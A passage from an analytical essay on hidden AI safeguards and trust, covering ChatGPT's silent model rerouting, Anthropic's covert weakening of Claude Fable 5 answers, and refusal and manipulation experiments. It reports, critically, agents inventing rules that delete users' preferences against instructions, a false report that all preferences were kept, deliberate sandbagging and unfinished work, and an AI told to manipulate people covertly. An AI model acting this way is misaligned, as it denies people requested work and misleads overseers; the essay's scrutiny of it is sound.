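An official also has a personal reason to prefer acceptance now. He gets the credit if he sounds confident and uptake rises this year, but if the claim proves wrong in five years, a successor may have to persuade a suspicious public to take the next vaccine. When the BSE inquiry reported, the Conservatives who had reassured the public were out of office, and a Labour government was answering for those reassurances in Parliament.

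To weigh a frank message against a confident one, an official would need to know how many people refuse a vaccine because of the frank message, and how many refuse a later vaccine because a confident message proved wrong. The experiments offer a rough guide to the first number but almost no evidence on the second. Participants in Batteux and colleagues' experiment only read a sentence telling them that a week had passed, and they saw one contradiction. In real life, people might forget the original announcement or hear journalists repeat it every evening, and they might see official advice change ten times.

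Participants said what they intended to do about a vaccine that did not exist, so the studies could not show whether they would actually get vaccinated. Those in Stedtnitz and colleagues' experiment were also unusually keen on vaccination to begin with. *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* says that openness "ensures long-term trust", but Petersen and his colleagues measured trust just after people had read a message.

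People may also lose trust in an official without changing their behaviour. Batteux and colleagues cite their own earlier work on investment, in which people trusted a forecaster less after an overconfident forecast failed, but did not withdraw their money. If people treat vaccines the same way, many will still get vaccinated but stop believing the official who recommended it. Vaccination rates would then stay high, and the loss of trust would go unnoticed until the official next needed people to believe him.

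## ChatGPT's unannounced switching of emotional conversations

In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some emotional messages in ChatGPT to a different AI model from the one the user had chosen. It had announced such a plan, but ChatGPT did not tell users when it switched models. OpenAI's stated aim was to protect users in distress, which makes this the AI case most like a doctor withholding information out of kindness.

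### How a switch worked

ChatGPT runs on several models, and many users could choose among them in a menu. The choices then included GPT-5, released the month before, and GPT-4o, an older model that some users had grown attached to and found warmer. Silent rerouting worked roughly like this:

1. The user picked a model, such as GPT-4o, and started a conversation.
2. The user sent a message that an automatic system judged to be sensitive or emotional.
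3. The system passed that message to another model, which wrote the reply. The reply appeared in the same conversation without a notice.
4. The chosen model took over again when the messages no longer seemed sensitive.

ChatGPT can choose a model for the user openly. GPT-5 had an "Auto" setting that switched between a quick model and a slower "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering, depending on the question. Users agreed to let ChatGPT choose when they picked Auto, but not when they picked GPT-4o.

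Users may have been able to check whether the model had been switched. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*, a news report from before the incident, users could hover over the "Regenerate" button to see which model had written an answer. But they would have had to suspect a switch to think of looking.

### What OpenAI announced and what users found

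On 26 August, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises weighed heavily on it. On 2 September, it said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with "signs of acute distress", to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the person had picked. It did not give a date or mention whether users would see the switch.

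On 27 September, a user reported on X that ChatGPT was already switching models without notice. The next day, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT. Technical data attached to some replies included the name of a model OpenAI had not documented, "gpt-5-chat-safety".

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded the same day in a statement reproduced by the blogger Willison (2025). He said OpenAI had started testing a "new safety routing system". When a conversation touched on sensitive and emotional topics, ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics. He said switching happened message by message and was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked".

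Lex's phrase "previously undisclosed" is only partly fair, because OpenAI had disclosed the plan 26 days earlier. It had not disclosed that the test had begun, and it did not notify users when it switched their conversations. The Decoder noted that the range of topics had also grown, from a safeguard for acute distress in the September announcement to any sensitive or emotional topic in Turley's statement.

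Lex concluded that ChatGPT also switched models when users expressed affection for the chatbot or curiosity about its nature. "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with GPT-5, but "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. (Nexus was the tester's name for the chatbot.)

The data are fairly good evidence that harmless messages caused switches, but weaker evidence of the rule behind them. The Decoder reports that other users got similar results. The two requests presumably followed different replies, so something earlier in the conversation may have mattered more than the compliment. Because Lex studied GPT-5, the analysis can't show how often ChatGPT overrode a choice of GPT-4o, which many of the angriest users objected to.

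Even if ChatGPT names the active model, as Turley promised, users may not learn which model wrote an earlier reply. If the system chooses a model for each message, GPT-4o might receive the question "which model are you?" and truthfully name itself, even though another model wrote the reply that made the user suspicious.

### What users objected to

Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* that many of the complaints came from paying subscribers, who could not turn the switching off or easily tell when it happened. One user complained of "silent overrides" and called the model menu "basically UI theater", meaning it only appeared to offer a choice. Nield compared the experience to watching television with the parental controls locked on when there are no children in the house.

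Lex argued that OpenAI was giving users a different product from the one they had selected, which might be a deceptive trade practice under Australian consumer law. This is one user's legal opinion, not a ruling. Lex also objected that if the safeguard is for acute distress, everyone it catches looks like a potential crisis case, even someone who only said something affectionate.

*TechCrunch*'s report, reposted as *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, says many experts and users welcomed the new safety features, while others accused OpenAI of treating adults like children.

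A label on each switched reply would have told users about the switch but given them no choice over it. It might also have made people feel more patronised, since a user who had just thanked the chatbot warmly would see that ChatGPT had treated the message as a warning sign. Someone in a real crisis might stop writing after seeing the label.

OpenAI may have left out a label for reasons like these, but that is a guess. The company described the switching as protective but did not explain why it gave no notice. The test may simply have been unfinished, or OpenAI may have hoped to avoid complaints. It also had its own interests to protect. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, lists protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals.

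### Why harmless messages set off the safeguard

The argument for rerouting is that some users are in serious danger. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* put the number of weekly users at more than 700 million that September, so this would be over a million people a week.

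These conversations are still a tiny share of the total, so false alarms are hard to avoid. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a detector caught 90% of these messages and wrongly flagged 1% of the others (both rates are invented), it would correctly flag 450 out of a million messages and wrongly flag nearly 10,000. About 96% of the switches would then affect messages with no such signs. OpenAI made the same point about its own measurements, comparing them to tests for a rare disease.

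Users could be right that ChatGPT was switching harmless messages, and OpenAI could also be right that it was trying to catch dangerous ones. A company might reasonably accept many false alarms if each one only gives the user a slightly stiffer reply, while a missed crisis could end in a death. That supports switching many messages, but it doesn't support hiding the switches from users. A notice matters more if most switches affect people who don't need them, because most of those people could safely have been told.

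### What the October figures measured

OpenAI also announced in October that replies falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% less common in several kinds of sensitive conversation. These figures mostly measure a new version of GPT-5, not the rerouting.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the default model of 15 August with the updated model that the company released on 3 October. The table shows the results of automated tests on deliberately difficult conversations, and of a separate comparison in which mental health clinicians judged the updated model against GPT-4o.

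| Kind of conversation | August GPT-5: replies meeting the standard | October GPT-5: replies meeting the standard | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 42% |

Rerouting may have contributed to the 65% improvement that OpenAI reported in real conversations about self-harm. OpenAI credited the improvement to "additional safeguards and the improved model", without separating the two.

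The clinicians' comparison gives more evidence about whether rerouting helps. From 3 October, OpenAI sent sensitive messages to the updated GPT-5 Instant, so a GPT-4o user whose message set off the safeguard would get a reply from a model that clinicians had found safer. This counts in the company's favour, although OpenAI wrote the standards and pairs of clinicians agreed on only 71% to 77% of judgements. The comparison also used hard cases, so it can't show whether GPT-5 gives a better answer to a message such as "That's amazing, Nexus."

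None of the figures compares a hidden switch with a visible one. They are evidence of OpenAI's ability, and perhaps its benevolence, but users who complained about secret switches were questioning its integrity.

### OpenAI's own rules on openness

OpenAI published the *Model Spec* quoted above a month after the switches came to light, so the wording in force in September may have differed. But the company had already named transparency as one of its commitments in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025).

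The October version counts deliberately withholding information as lying if the information would materially change what the user understands to be true. It tells the assistant to be forthright about its actions, especially "anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential". It also bans white lies. For example, if a man who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him, the assistant should not say she surely will just to calm him down.

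A person who selects GPT-4o would probably be surprised to get a reply from another model. OpenAI could respond that these rules govern what a model writes, not which model the service uses, and that ChatGPT was supposed to answer honestly if asked. It could add that the rule against lying is a default the company can override with explicit instructions.

That defence is rather narrow. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the Spec also contains public commitments about how the company deploys its models. In one that covers ChatGPT, OpenAI promises further transparency when it adapts its models' behaviour "in significant ways". The post of 2 September partly kept this promise, and Turley's statement went further, but he made it only after users had found the switches. OpenAI seems to have technically followed its rule against lying but fallen short of its promise to be forthright.

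### What changed afterwards

On 3 October, OpenAI said in its release notes that ChatGPT would now send sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant, which was faster than a reasoning model and, according to the company, just as good at handling them. ChatGPT would "continue to tell users which model is active when asked".

On 11 December, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of its free and cheapest paid plans to a reasoning model for questions that might benefit from more thought. It said it wanted "to maximize choice", and did not mention the safety switches in the announcement.

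OpenAI was more open about a safeguard it introduced in January 2026. ChatGPT began estimating whether an account belonged to someone under 18, so that it could apply extra protections. Users could check whether those protections had been applied to their account, and adults wrongly classed as under 18 could prove their age with a selfie.

It is unclear whether ChatGPT now marks every safety switch. In *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes seeing the message "GPT‑5 was used to respond to this message" while the menu still showed GPT-4o. So ChatGPT has labeled at least some switches, but the user still called this one an undisclosed substitution.

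In February 2026, programmers made a similar complaint about Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. They claimed in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, that the tool was quietly using an older model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* confirms that the company may send requests to GPT-5.2 if they look like risky cybersecurity work. This is mainly meant to protect other people from the user.

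### Whether the switches damaged trust

Much of the evidence on users' reactions comes from their online posts, and people who post about a product are often unusually angry at it or fond of it. Users in distress who were helped by a reply from the other model had little reason to post about it, and may never have known that the model had changed.

Anger at the secrecy is also hard to separate from attachment to GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI openly announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later, and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes the response as immediate and emotional. Some of the anger in September would therefore probably have arisen even if ChatGPT had labelled every switch.

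The same paper compared GPT-4o with two later OpenAI models in 14 emotionally difficult conversations and found that the models differed in caution but not in empathy. A user who found a switched reply cold may have been noticing its caution. But neither later model was the one Lex identified.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from #Keep4o, a campaign against the removal of GPT-4o. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, 13% expressed practical dependence on it, and 6% expressed both, so roughly two-thirds expressed neither. Loss of choice was a separate theme, and one user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Some people evidently objected to losing control on principle. However, these posts were about a removal that everyone could see, so they provide little evidence of how people react to secrecy.

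A much larger study of the campaign, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), did look at trust in the company. It put 17,335 posts, about 30% of those it could classify, into a group that combined opinions of OpenAI with experiences of GPT-4o. That total doesn't separate people who had lost trust in the company from those who just missed the model.

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases Reddit posts that are closer to the September complaints. One user says ChatGPT ignores the model they pick and then lectures them, and another says safety updates are blocking conversations they had been having safely for months. Both objected to the behavior itself, so telling them about it would not have been enough.

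Secrecy probably does some harm of its own, because it makes users doubt even the replies that weren't switched, much as a doctor who softens results makes patients doubt honest reassurance. Users can't tell whether a dull reply labeled GPT-4o came from GPT-4o or from another model.

Posts can't show whether these users cancelled their subscriptions or stopped confiding in ChatGPT. Cancellations would be an imperfect measure because people also leave over price. OpenAI could get a clearer answer by notifying a random half of the users whose conversations it switches, then comparing how many in each half return with another personal problem. To measure the effect of finding out afterward, it would also have to tell some of the other half later.

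## Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard and the later accusations of sabotage

OpenAI at least described its unannounced model switches as a way to protect the person typing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put a hidden safeguard into Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 to protect the public from AI development that moves too fast. The safeguard also happened to hinder Anthropic's competitors. The users whose requests it affected gained nothing from it, so this was not protective withholding. The case is relevant here because users accused Claude of sabotaging their work that November, which gives some idea of what people suspect months after a discovery.

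### Which requests the safeguard affected

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and a less restricted version of the same model, Mythos 5, to a few trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a 319-page safety document dated 9 June, covers both versions. Anthropic rewrote the passage about the hidden safeguard two days later, but Willison (2026) and Gizmodo quote the original.

The safeguard applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on building the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were software for a model's first and largest stage of training, systems that spread training over many computers, and the design of specialised chips. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but Anthropic made the answers less effective. To do this, it could alter the text that reached the model, steer the model's internal calculations, or slightly adjust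 its parameters. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Press accounts differ on the details. Fortune (2026) reported on 10 June that Fable 5 gave weakened answers to requests about AI development without notice, but openly redirected requests about cybersecurity and biology to a less powerful model. A day later, another Fortune article (2026) said that requests about AI development went silently to a less capable model. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, listed biosecurity among the silently redirected topics.

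The first account is correct. According to the original card, Fable 5 would "not fall back to a different model" for requests about AI development, and this safeguard was hidden, unlike those for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The revised card also says the first version of the safeguard modified the model's capabilities while it ran. ChatGPT's users had sometimes received answers from a model they had not chosen, whereas Fable 5's users got their chosen model working below its ability.

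Anthropic says in the revised card that it feared helping other developers build powerful systems without adequate protections, though it was uncertain how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and Anthropic wanted to avoid helping those most willing to break the ban. A company that slows its rivals for the sake of safety also benefits commercially, so Anthropic's motives are as hard to separate as those of the officials who reassured people about beef.

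The original passage did not explain why the safeguard had to be hidden. Anthropic gave its reasons only when it apologised.

### Published in a document but invisible in use

Anthropic had publicly disclosed the safeguard, but only on page 13 of the card, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* points out. A customer who got a weak answer had no sign that the safeguard had caused it. This falls somewhere between deception and announced withholding, as if a hospital mentioned in its annual report that doctors give incomplete results to about three patients in 10,000, but never told those patients.

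Willison learned of the passage from Jonathon Ready's article *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The passage was in a public document, so nobody had to catch a bad answer to discover the safeguard. One person who reads such a document closely can inform every customer within a day, whereas a doctor's other patients usually hear nothing when one patient finds the truth in her file. The safeguard affected very few requests, but its discovery gave everyone who used Fable 5 for machine learning a reason to wonder whether theirs were among them.

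### The backlash and the apology

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". Will Brown, of the start-up Prime Intellect, told WIRED that Anthropic seemed to be claiming that nobody else could be trusted to do AI research. According to a copy of that article, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, he added that developers would not know whether they were breaking the rules, because Anthropic would never alert them. He also worried that a secretly weakened model could hinder firms that test AI models for safety and reliability.

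Some critics objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy. A notice on each weakened answer would not have satisfied Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, who argued that the company with the best model should stop using it for its own frontier AI work and let everyone else use it.

Anthropic backed down on 10 June, the day after it published the card. In a statement to WIRED, which Willison (2026) reproduces, it apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests in the Claude app would now go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user would see a notice every time. Developers who connect their own software to Claude would get a refusal with a reason.

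### Fewer false alarms or failures people can recognise

Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one to find out where it begins. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time, and Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 quickly. A hidden safeguard can also be narrower, so it catches fewer harmless requests.

Events after the change partly support this. In the revised card, Anthropic acknowledges that it put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and that it still had to make its detection more precise. It also promises on a help page to reduce false positives. One user, commenting on the essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, described being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly faulty mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The user said the work was still good and that they would not have noticed the switch without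 the notice.

Visible safeguards can interrupt a lot of work. In one set of coding tests described in the card, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts set off a safety refusal, and Opus 4.8 took over. Fable 5 scored 84.3% on these tests and Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. The cybersecurity safeguard may have caused most of these refusals, so the 20.9% figure doesn't measure how often the AI development safeguard gives false alarms.

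*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* sets out the critics' main reply, that a researcher could never know whether the safeguard had affected a request. Claude might appear to be doing its best while "sandbagging", or performing below its ability. The essay adds that an uncharitable reader might believe Claude would actively sabotage research, an allegation people made five months later.

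This matters in research because experiments often fail for ordinary reasons. A researcher whose training run goes badly normally learns something about her idea. If the assistant may have weakened the code, she learns much less and could abandon a good idea. According to the card, early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, which a user could easily have mistaken for ordinary errors.

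Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard affected 0.03% of requests is also less reassuring than it looks. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and these organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened the answers to 30% of their requests. They were probably heavy users, which would make the share smaller. If, for illustration, 10% of ordinary answers and 50% of weakened answers fail, an affected organisation that sent 10,000 requests would see 1,500 failures among its 3,000 weakened answers and 700 among the other 7,000. About 68% of its failures would then involve a weakened answer, compared with none at unaffected organisations.

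A company training a frontier model could have guessed that it was in the affected group, but a university team working on a small language model could not be sure. That uncertainty would have made the team's failures hard to interpret even if Anthropic had never weakened an answer.

The argument for narrow targeting is partly right, since a hidden safeguard probably does spare some people a worse answer. But people who get a false alarm from a visible safeguard know about it, and can check the answer or get help elsewhere. The hidden safeguard did less damage to answers but caused doubt among far more people once they had heard of it.

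### What Anthropic's constitution asks of Claude

*Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organisation Forethought, quotes Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. The constitution says Claude should either help to the best of its ability or make clear where it is failing to, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". Claude may openly decline a request, but it should not pretend to help. Fable 5's weakened answers look very much like the conduct the constitution rules out.

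Anthropic could respond that the constitution governs how it trains the model, and that here it weakened the model from outside. This is technically reasonable, like the defence open to OpenAI under its *Model Spec*, and Forethought calls the safeguard only "plausibly" contrary to the constitution. But people read the constitution to learn what to expect from Claude, and someone who gets a bad answer doesn't much care which part of the system caused it.

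Forethought suggests that companies should apply such standards to the whole system, including anything they add after training, and should pledge not to use undisclosed interventions of this kind. A company could use the same technique to make an honest model less honest about one sensitive topic or with one group of users, and it might not disclose this. After the June change, a flagged request produced either an open refusal or a labelled answer from another model, which is much closer to the constitution's guidance.

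### The accusations of November 2026

In late November, developers began posting that Claude was sabotaging their machine-learning work. The fullest account is Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026), which is rather sympathetic to the accusers but also reports the replies.

A pixel artist known as Astropulse wrote that he had been sceptical of the claim and had tested it on his own work. An image model that Claude had helped him build still produced broken pictures after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced clean ones after 4,000. Edwin Arbus, who works in communications at Anthropic, replied that the comparison was unfair because the Neon session had started from Claude's work.

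Pietro Schirano, a start-up founder, claimed that Claude tries to sabotage AI research "at every stage". Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, a Vietnamese news report, mentions that he had a contract with Anthropic, so he was not an obvious enemy of the company.

The most detailed accusation had little to do with AI research. Jake Kozloski runs Keeper, a matchmaking service that uses AI. He accused Claude of secretly adding a rule to ignore members' preferences about skin tone, and of deliberately spoiling a model that estimates IQ. He published logs on the first of these, which he described as follows:

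- On 15 October, an engineer instructed Claude to test every preference that members had listed about looks, including skin tone.
- On 20 October, the head of machine learning asked for all of them to stay unless they made the results less accurate. Within about an hour and a half, helper agents (AI agents working on parts of the job) had marked ethnicity and skin tone as "protected" and set them aside.
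- On 22 October, Claude assured the engineer that the skin-tone preferences would stay. An agent reviewing the code recommended that a person should decide, but another agent deleted them.
- On 19 November, Claude drafted a message to the head of machine learning stating that every preference was included. Eleven minutes later, it noted that one in seven of the members it had sampled had no usable preferences about looks.

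Keeper estimates that about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences completely. Some also lost unrelated preferences. A member who had asked for "light skin and blue eyes" lost the preference for blue eyes as well.

If the logs are accurate, Claude broke a clear instruction and wrote at least one false message about it. This is a serious fault, but it isn't good evidence of a plan. The same rule removed preferences for features that Keeper's model didn't track, such as freckles, which looks more like clumsy filtering. Crémieux, one of two people Kozloski invited to check the logs, thought the word "silently" went too far. On 22 October, Claude had told the engineer that "the fix drops those preferences", and a line in the summary for reviewers mentioned it. Kozloski replied that no human read every line of code at a company that ships about a million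 lines a week.

### Anthropic's denial and the limits on Fable 5.2

Arbus wrote on X that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work." He blamed overcaution, Anthropic's term for when Claude "gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself during long-running tasks". According to Soha, he added that this also happened outside machine learning and in Anthropic's internal work. In the same X post, he confirmed that Anthropic had used hidden safeguards for the first two days after Fable 5's launch.

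Overcaution fits the Keeper case fairly well, since one agent invented a rule and other agents then treated it as settled. A matchmaking service also has little to do with frontier AI development, so the June safeguard would probably not have affected it even if the safeguard had still been running.

But Anthropic had added a new restriction by then. In November, it disclosed that it had trained Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to hold back certain abilities that could directly speed up the creation of new AI systems. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a Russian news report, says the company stated that this should not interfere with ordinary programming, hardware development or traditional machine-learning research. The report adds that Arbus had seen overcaution in models without these changes, including Opus 5.5. Keeper's code lists Opus 5.5 as a co-author,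 so the new limits can't easily explain what happened with Keeper either.

The same report gives figures from the Mythos 5.2 system card that make some of the complaints more believable. In one group of tests on open-ended research, the model stopped without running an experiment in 63% of sessions. In repeated coding tests, 6% to 13% of sessions ended with the model leaving work unfinished that it could have done, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) also reports the 63% figure, as an example of behaviour that can look like sabotage. Later tests found that different instructions could reduce the early stops. Users who complained that Claude gave up on research may therefore have described its behaviour accurately but misjudged the cause.

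El Observador's *Anthropic niega que Claude “sabotee” trabajos* reports that Arbus maintained that the limits on Fable 5.2 affect what the model can do but do not silently sabotage work. A model that lacks an ability is different from one that the company weakens when a particular request arrives. However, a researcher with a failed training run still can't tell whether the limit contributed to it, so part of the critics' objection from June still applies. Outsiders can at least measure a permanent limit by giving the same research tasks to Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

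### Why a chatbot's confession proves little

Some users put the accusation to Claude. When one pressed it about the Keeper story, it replied, "That was sabotage of that user, full stop," but added that it could not "confirm or rule out a motive".

Drew Breunig, the founder of the company Cmpnd, argued that asking a model about its own behaviour proves nothing. According to Soha and El Observador, he pointed out that a chatbot will nearly always apologise if someone confronts it after a frustrating session, even if its original choice was right. A confession the chatbot would have given anyway is uninformative, like reassurance from a doctor who reassures every patient.

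Asking a different company's model is only slightly better if the question is leading. Kozloski said he simply told Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code. A developer known as Wappy asked Neon to find where Claude had added "unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense", and Neon classed 142 of 413 changes as "security theater". Some of that criticism may be fair. But neither audit seems to have included a check for the same faults in code written by people or other models, a comparison that would show whether Claude's code was unusual.

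Another complaint included a partial comparison between AI and human mistakes. Youssof Al Toukhi, who makes mobile games, said Claude had treated a four-day-old draft consultation paper as law and broken advertising tracking for 60% of his test players. He counted 58 such policies in his game. In his own audit, he attributed about 40 to AI agents and the rest to his colleagues or to defaults that nobody had built. He might never have looked for his colleagues' mistakes if he hadn't suspected Claude.

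### Whether the June discovery changed how people saw later errors

Before June, a programmer who found a strange rule in her code would most likely have called it a bug. Afterwards, she knew of a documented case in which Anthropic had secretly weakened answers, so it was at least possible that the rule was deliberate.

Several people made this connection in November. Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development, told Arbus it was "really hard to trust you guys given you've done this in the past". Screenshots of the original June card circulated again, and one user presented the card as proof that Anthropic admits to sabotage. The original card was still on Anthropic's website, with no note that the company had replaced it. Arbus therefore had to explain the abandoned policy as well as deny the new accusation.

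This is good evidence that people used the June incident to support their suspicions. It is weaker evidence that the incident caused them, because there are several other explanations:

- The limits on Fable 5.2 were new and real. Breunig thought Anthropic had lost the trust of communities working at the frontier of AI, but he cited these limits as the reason, and Anthropic had disclosed them itself.
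- Claude may really have become more frustrating to work with. The test results for Mythos 5.2 suggest this, and people would have complained about unfinished work whatever had happened in June.
- The posts encouraged more people to look for sabotage. Astropulse tested his work after reading other people's claims, and anyone who searches a large body of code for something odd will probably find it.
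- Neon gave developers an easy way to get a second opinion on Claude's work, so they may have noticed faults that they would previously have missed.
- Some of the sabotage could have been real. The published evidence doesn't establish this, but a denial from Anthropic doesn't exclude it.

The third and fourth of these probably contributed to the Keeper case, since Kozloski used Neon to look for sabotage after the first posts had spread. It is unclear whether he would have used the word "sabotage" without the June incident.

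Researchers could help answer the question by showing programmers the same faulty work, telling half of them that Claude produced it and the other half that another company's model did. They could then remind some people in each group about the June safeguard. If the reminder made people more likely to call Claude's error deliberate but had little effect on how they judged the other model, the earlier discovery would be the likely cause. Nobody seems to have run this experiment yet.

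Anthropic's denial, like a promise made after a lie, depends on people trusting a company they already doubt. Arbus asked people who had complained for their session IDs so that Anthropic could investigate. The offer is sensible, but it leaves the investigation to the company under suspicion, and Verdon asked for outside tests instead.

Anthropic published the June safeguard itself, which counts in its favour, because keeping another one completely secret would have departed from that practice. A suspicious customer might reply that the company had learned from the backlash how damaging disclosure can be.

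## Experiments with AI systems that refuse, flatter or manipulate

The people who complained about ChatGPT and Claude chose to speak up, and nobody had recorded how much they trusted either system beforehand. Experimenters can control what an AI system withholds and ask every participant the same questions. Three recent papers do this, but none of them studies users who discover that an AI left something out for their own good.

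### Vague answers and open refusals

Chatbots refuse some requests because the answer could help someone do harm. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of refusing with 480 participants in the United States. Each participant asked each of four chatbots two questions, such as "What are some interesting experiments with household chemicals?" The researchers gave participants a motive to imagine for every question. For the chemicals question, the motive was either preparing a school science lesson or causing dangerous reactions.

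OpenAI's GPT-4o had written five kinds of answer in advance:

- A direct refusal, such as "I can't answer that."
- An explained refusal, which also gives the reason.
- A redirection, which declines but offers information on a safer, related topic.
- Partial compliance, which is deliberately vague or incomplete but doesn't say so. It might mention that reactions depend on temperature, for example, without describing an experiment.
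- Full compliance, which answers the question.

Participants got full answers to four of their questions and one of each other kind to the rest. They rated each answer from 1 to 7 as soon as they had read it. These are the average ratings that Zheng and colleagues' estimates imply:

| Kind of answer | Helpful | Satisfying | Transparent | Frustrating | Would use the chatbot again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
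| Full compliance | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 | 5.49 |
| Partial compliance | 3.96 | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 | 4.28 |
| Redirection | 2.59 | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 | 3.24 |
| Explained refusal | 2.30 | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 | 3.30 |
| Direct refusal | 1.70 | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 | 2.51 |

Participants preferred a vague answer, or partial compliance, to a direct refusal. Partial compliance scored 1.42 points lower for helpfulness than a full answer, and a direct refusal scored 3.68 points lower.

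Participants rated partial compliance, in which the chatbot gave vague answers, about as transparent as an explained refusal, although only the explained refusal told them that the chatbot was withholding anything. They did notice that the vague answers gave little information, rating them 1.34 points lower than full answers for how far the chatbot had complied, but a vague answer can easily look like the chatbot's best effort.

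Participants gave all these ratings before the debriefing, and Zheng and colleagues report none from after it. The ratings therefore measure a preference before discovery, like those of the cancer patients who rated the more hopeful doctor higher. The participants also had little at stake, since someone pretending to be a teacher doesn't have to face a real class without an experiment.

It is also unclear why people liked partial compliance. It gave them some information on their topic and spared them a refusal. The experiment did not test an answer that gave the same information and added, "I've left out the quantities because they could be dangerous." If people liked that answer just as much, a chatbot could say what it was withholding without becoming much less popular. A much lower rating would mean that the appeal of partial compliance depends on people not knowing that something was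 left out.

Zheng and colleagues recommend that designers use partial compliance, but they found that nine language models used it less often than other kinds of refusal. This may be partly because reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked it lowest.

The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 worked in roughly the same way, and developers were furious when they found out. Developers had far more to lose than people playing a role for a few minutes, so the two reactions aren't directly comparable. Still, a company that adopted partial compliance because people rated it highly would be relying on raters who may not have known that the chatbot was holding back.

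The vague answers were also mainly meant to stop users from harming others, so most of this was not protective withholding.

### Finding out that an AI was manipulative

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) did ask people about an AI after revealing what it had been doing. Their 488 participants, also in the United States, rated how far they believed several statements, then asked an AI for advice on a related topic. The researchers had instructed the AI to push each person towards something harmful without admitting it. For example, if someone asked about managing money, it might steer them towards high-risk decisions.

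Of the 488 participants, 250 saw what looked like an ordinary chat. The other 238 used an interface called DISARM, which warned them after the AI's third reply that the AI could be manipulative. It also labelled replies that used tactics such as flattery or false urgency. Participants could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase, how it might influence them and what the AI stood to gain.

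The warnings greatly reduced the AI's influence. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw them moved an average of 3.3 points towards the belief the AI was promoting, compared with 15.3 points for people in the ordinary chat.

The warnings also lowered people's opinion of the AI. Agreement that it had good intentions averaged 3.51 out of 7 among people who saw the warnings and 5.02 among those who didn't (*d* = −0.84). The warnings lowered ratings of how ethical it was by about as much (*d* = −0.85), but had a smaller effect on ratings of how capable it was (*d* = −0.52). In Mayer and colleagues' terms, they damaged the AI's perceived benevolence and integrity more than its perceived ability.

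This AI had a hidden incentive and was not trying to protect anyone, so people who thought it meant them harm were right. A chatbot that left out a frightening survival rate to spare someone's feelings would have a kinder motive, and the experiments on lies between people suggest that motives matter a good deal. The drop of a point and a half therefore can't be used to estimate how far trust would fall after a protective omission. It could easily be too high for trust in the chatbot's intentions, and it might be closer for trust in its honesty.

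### What changed after the debriefing

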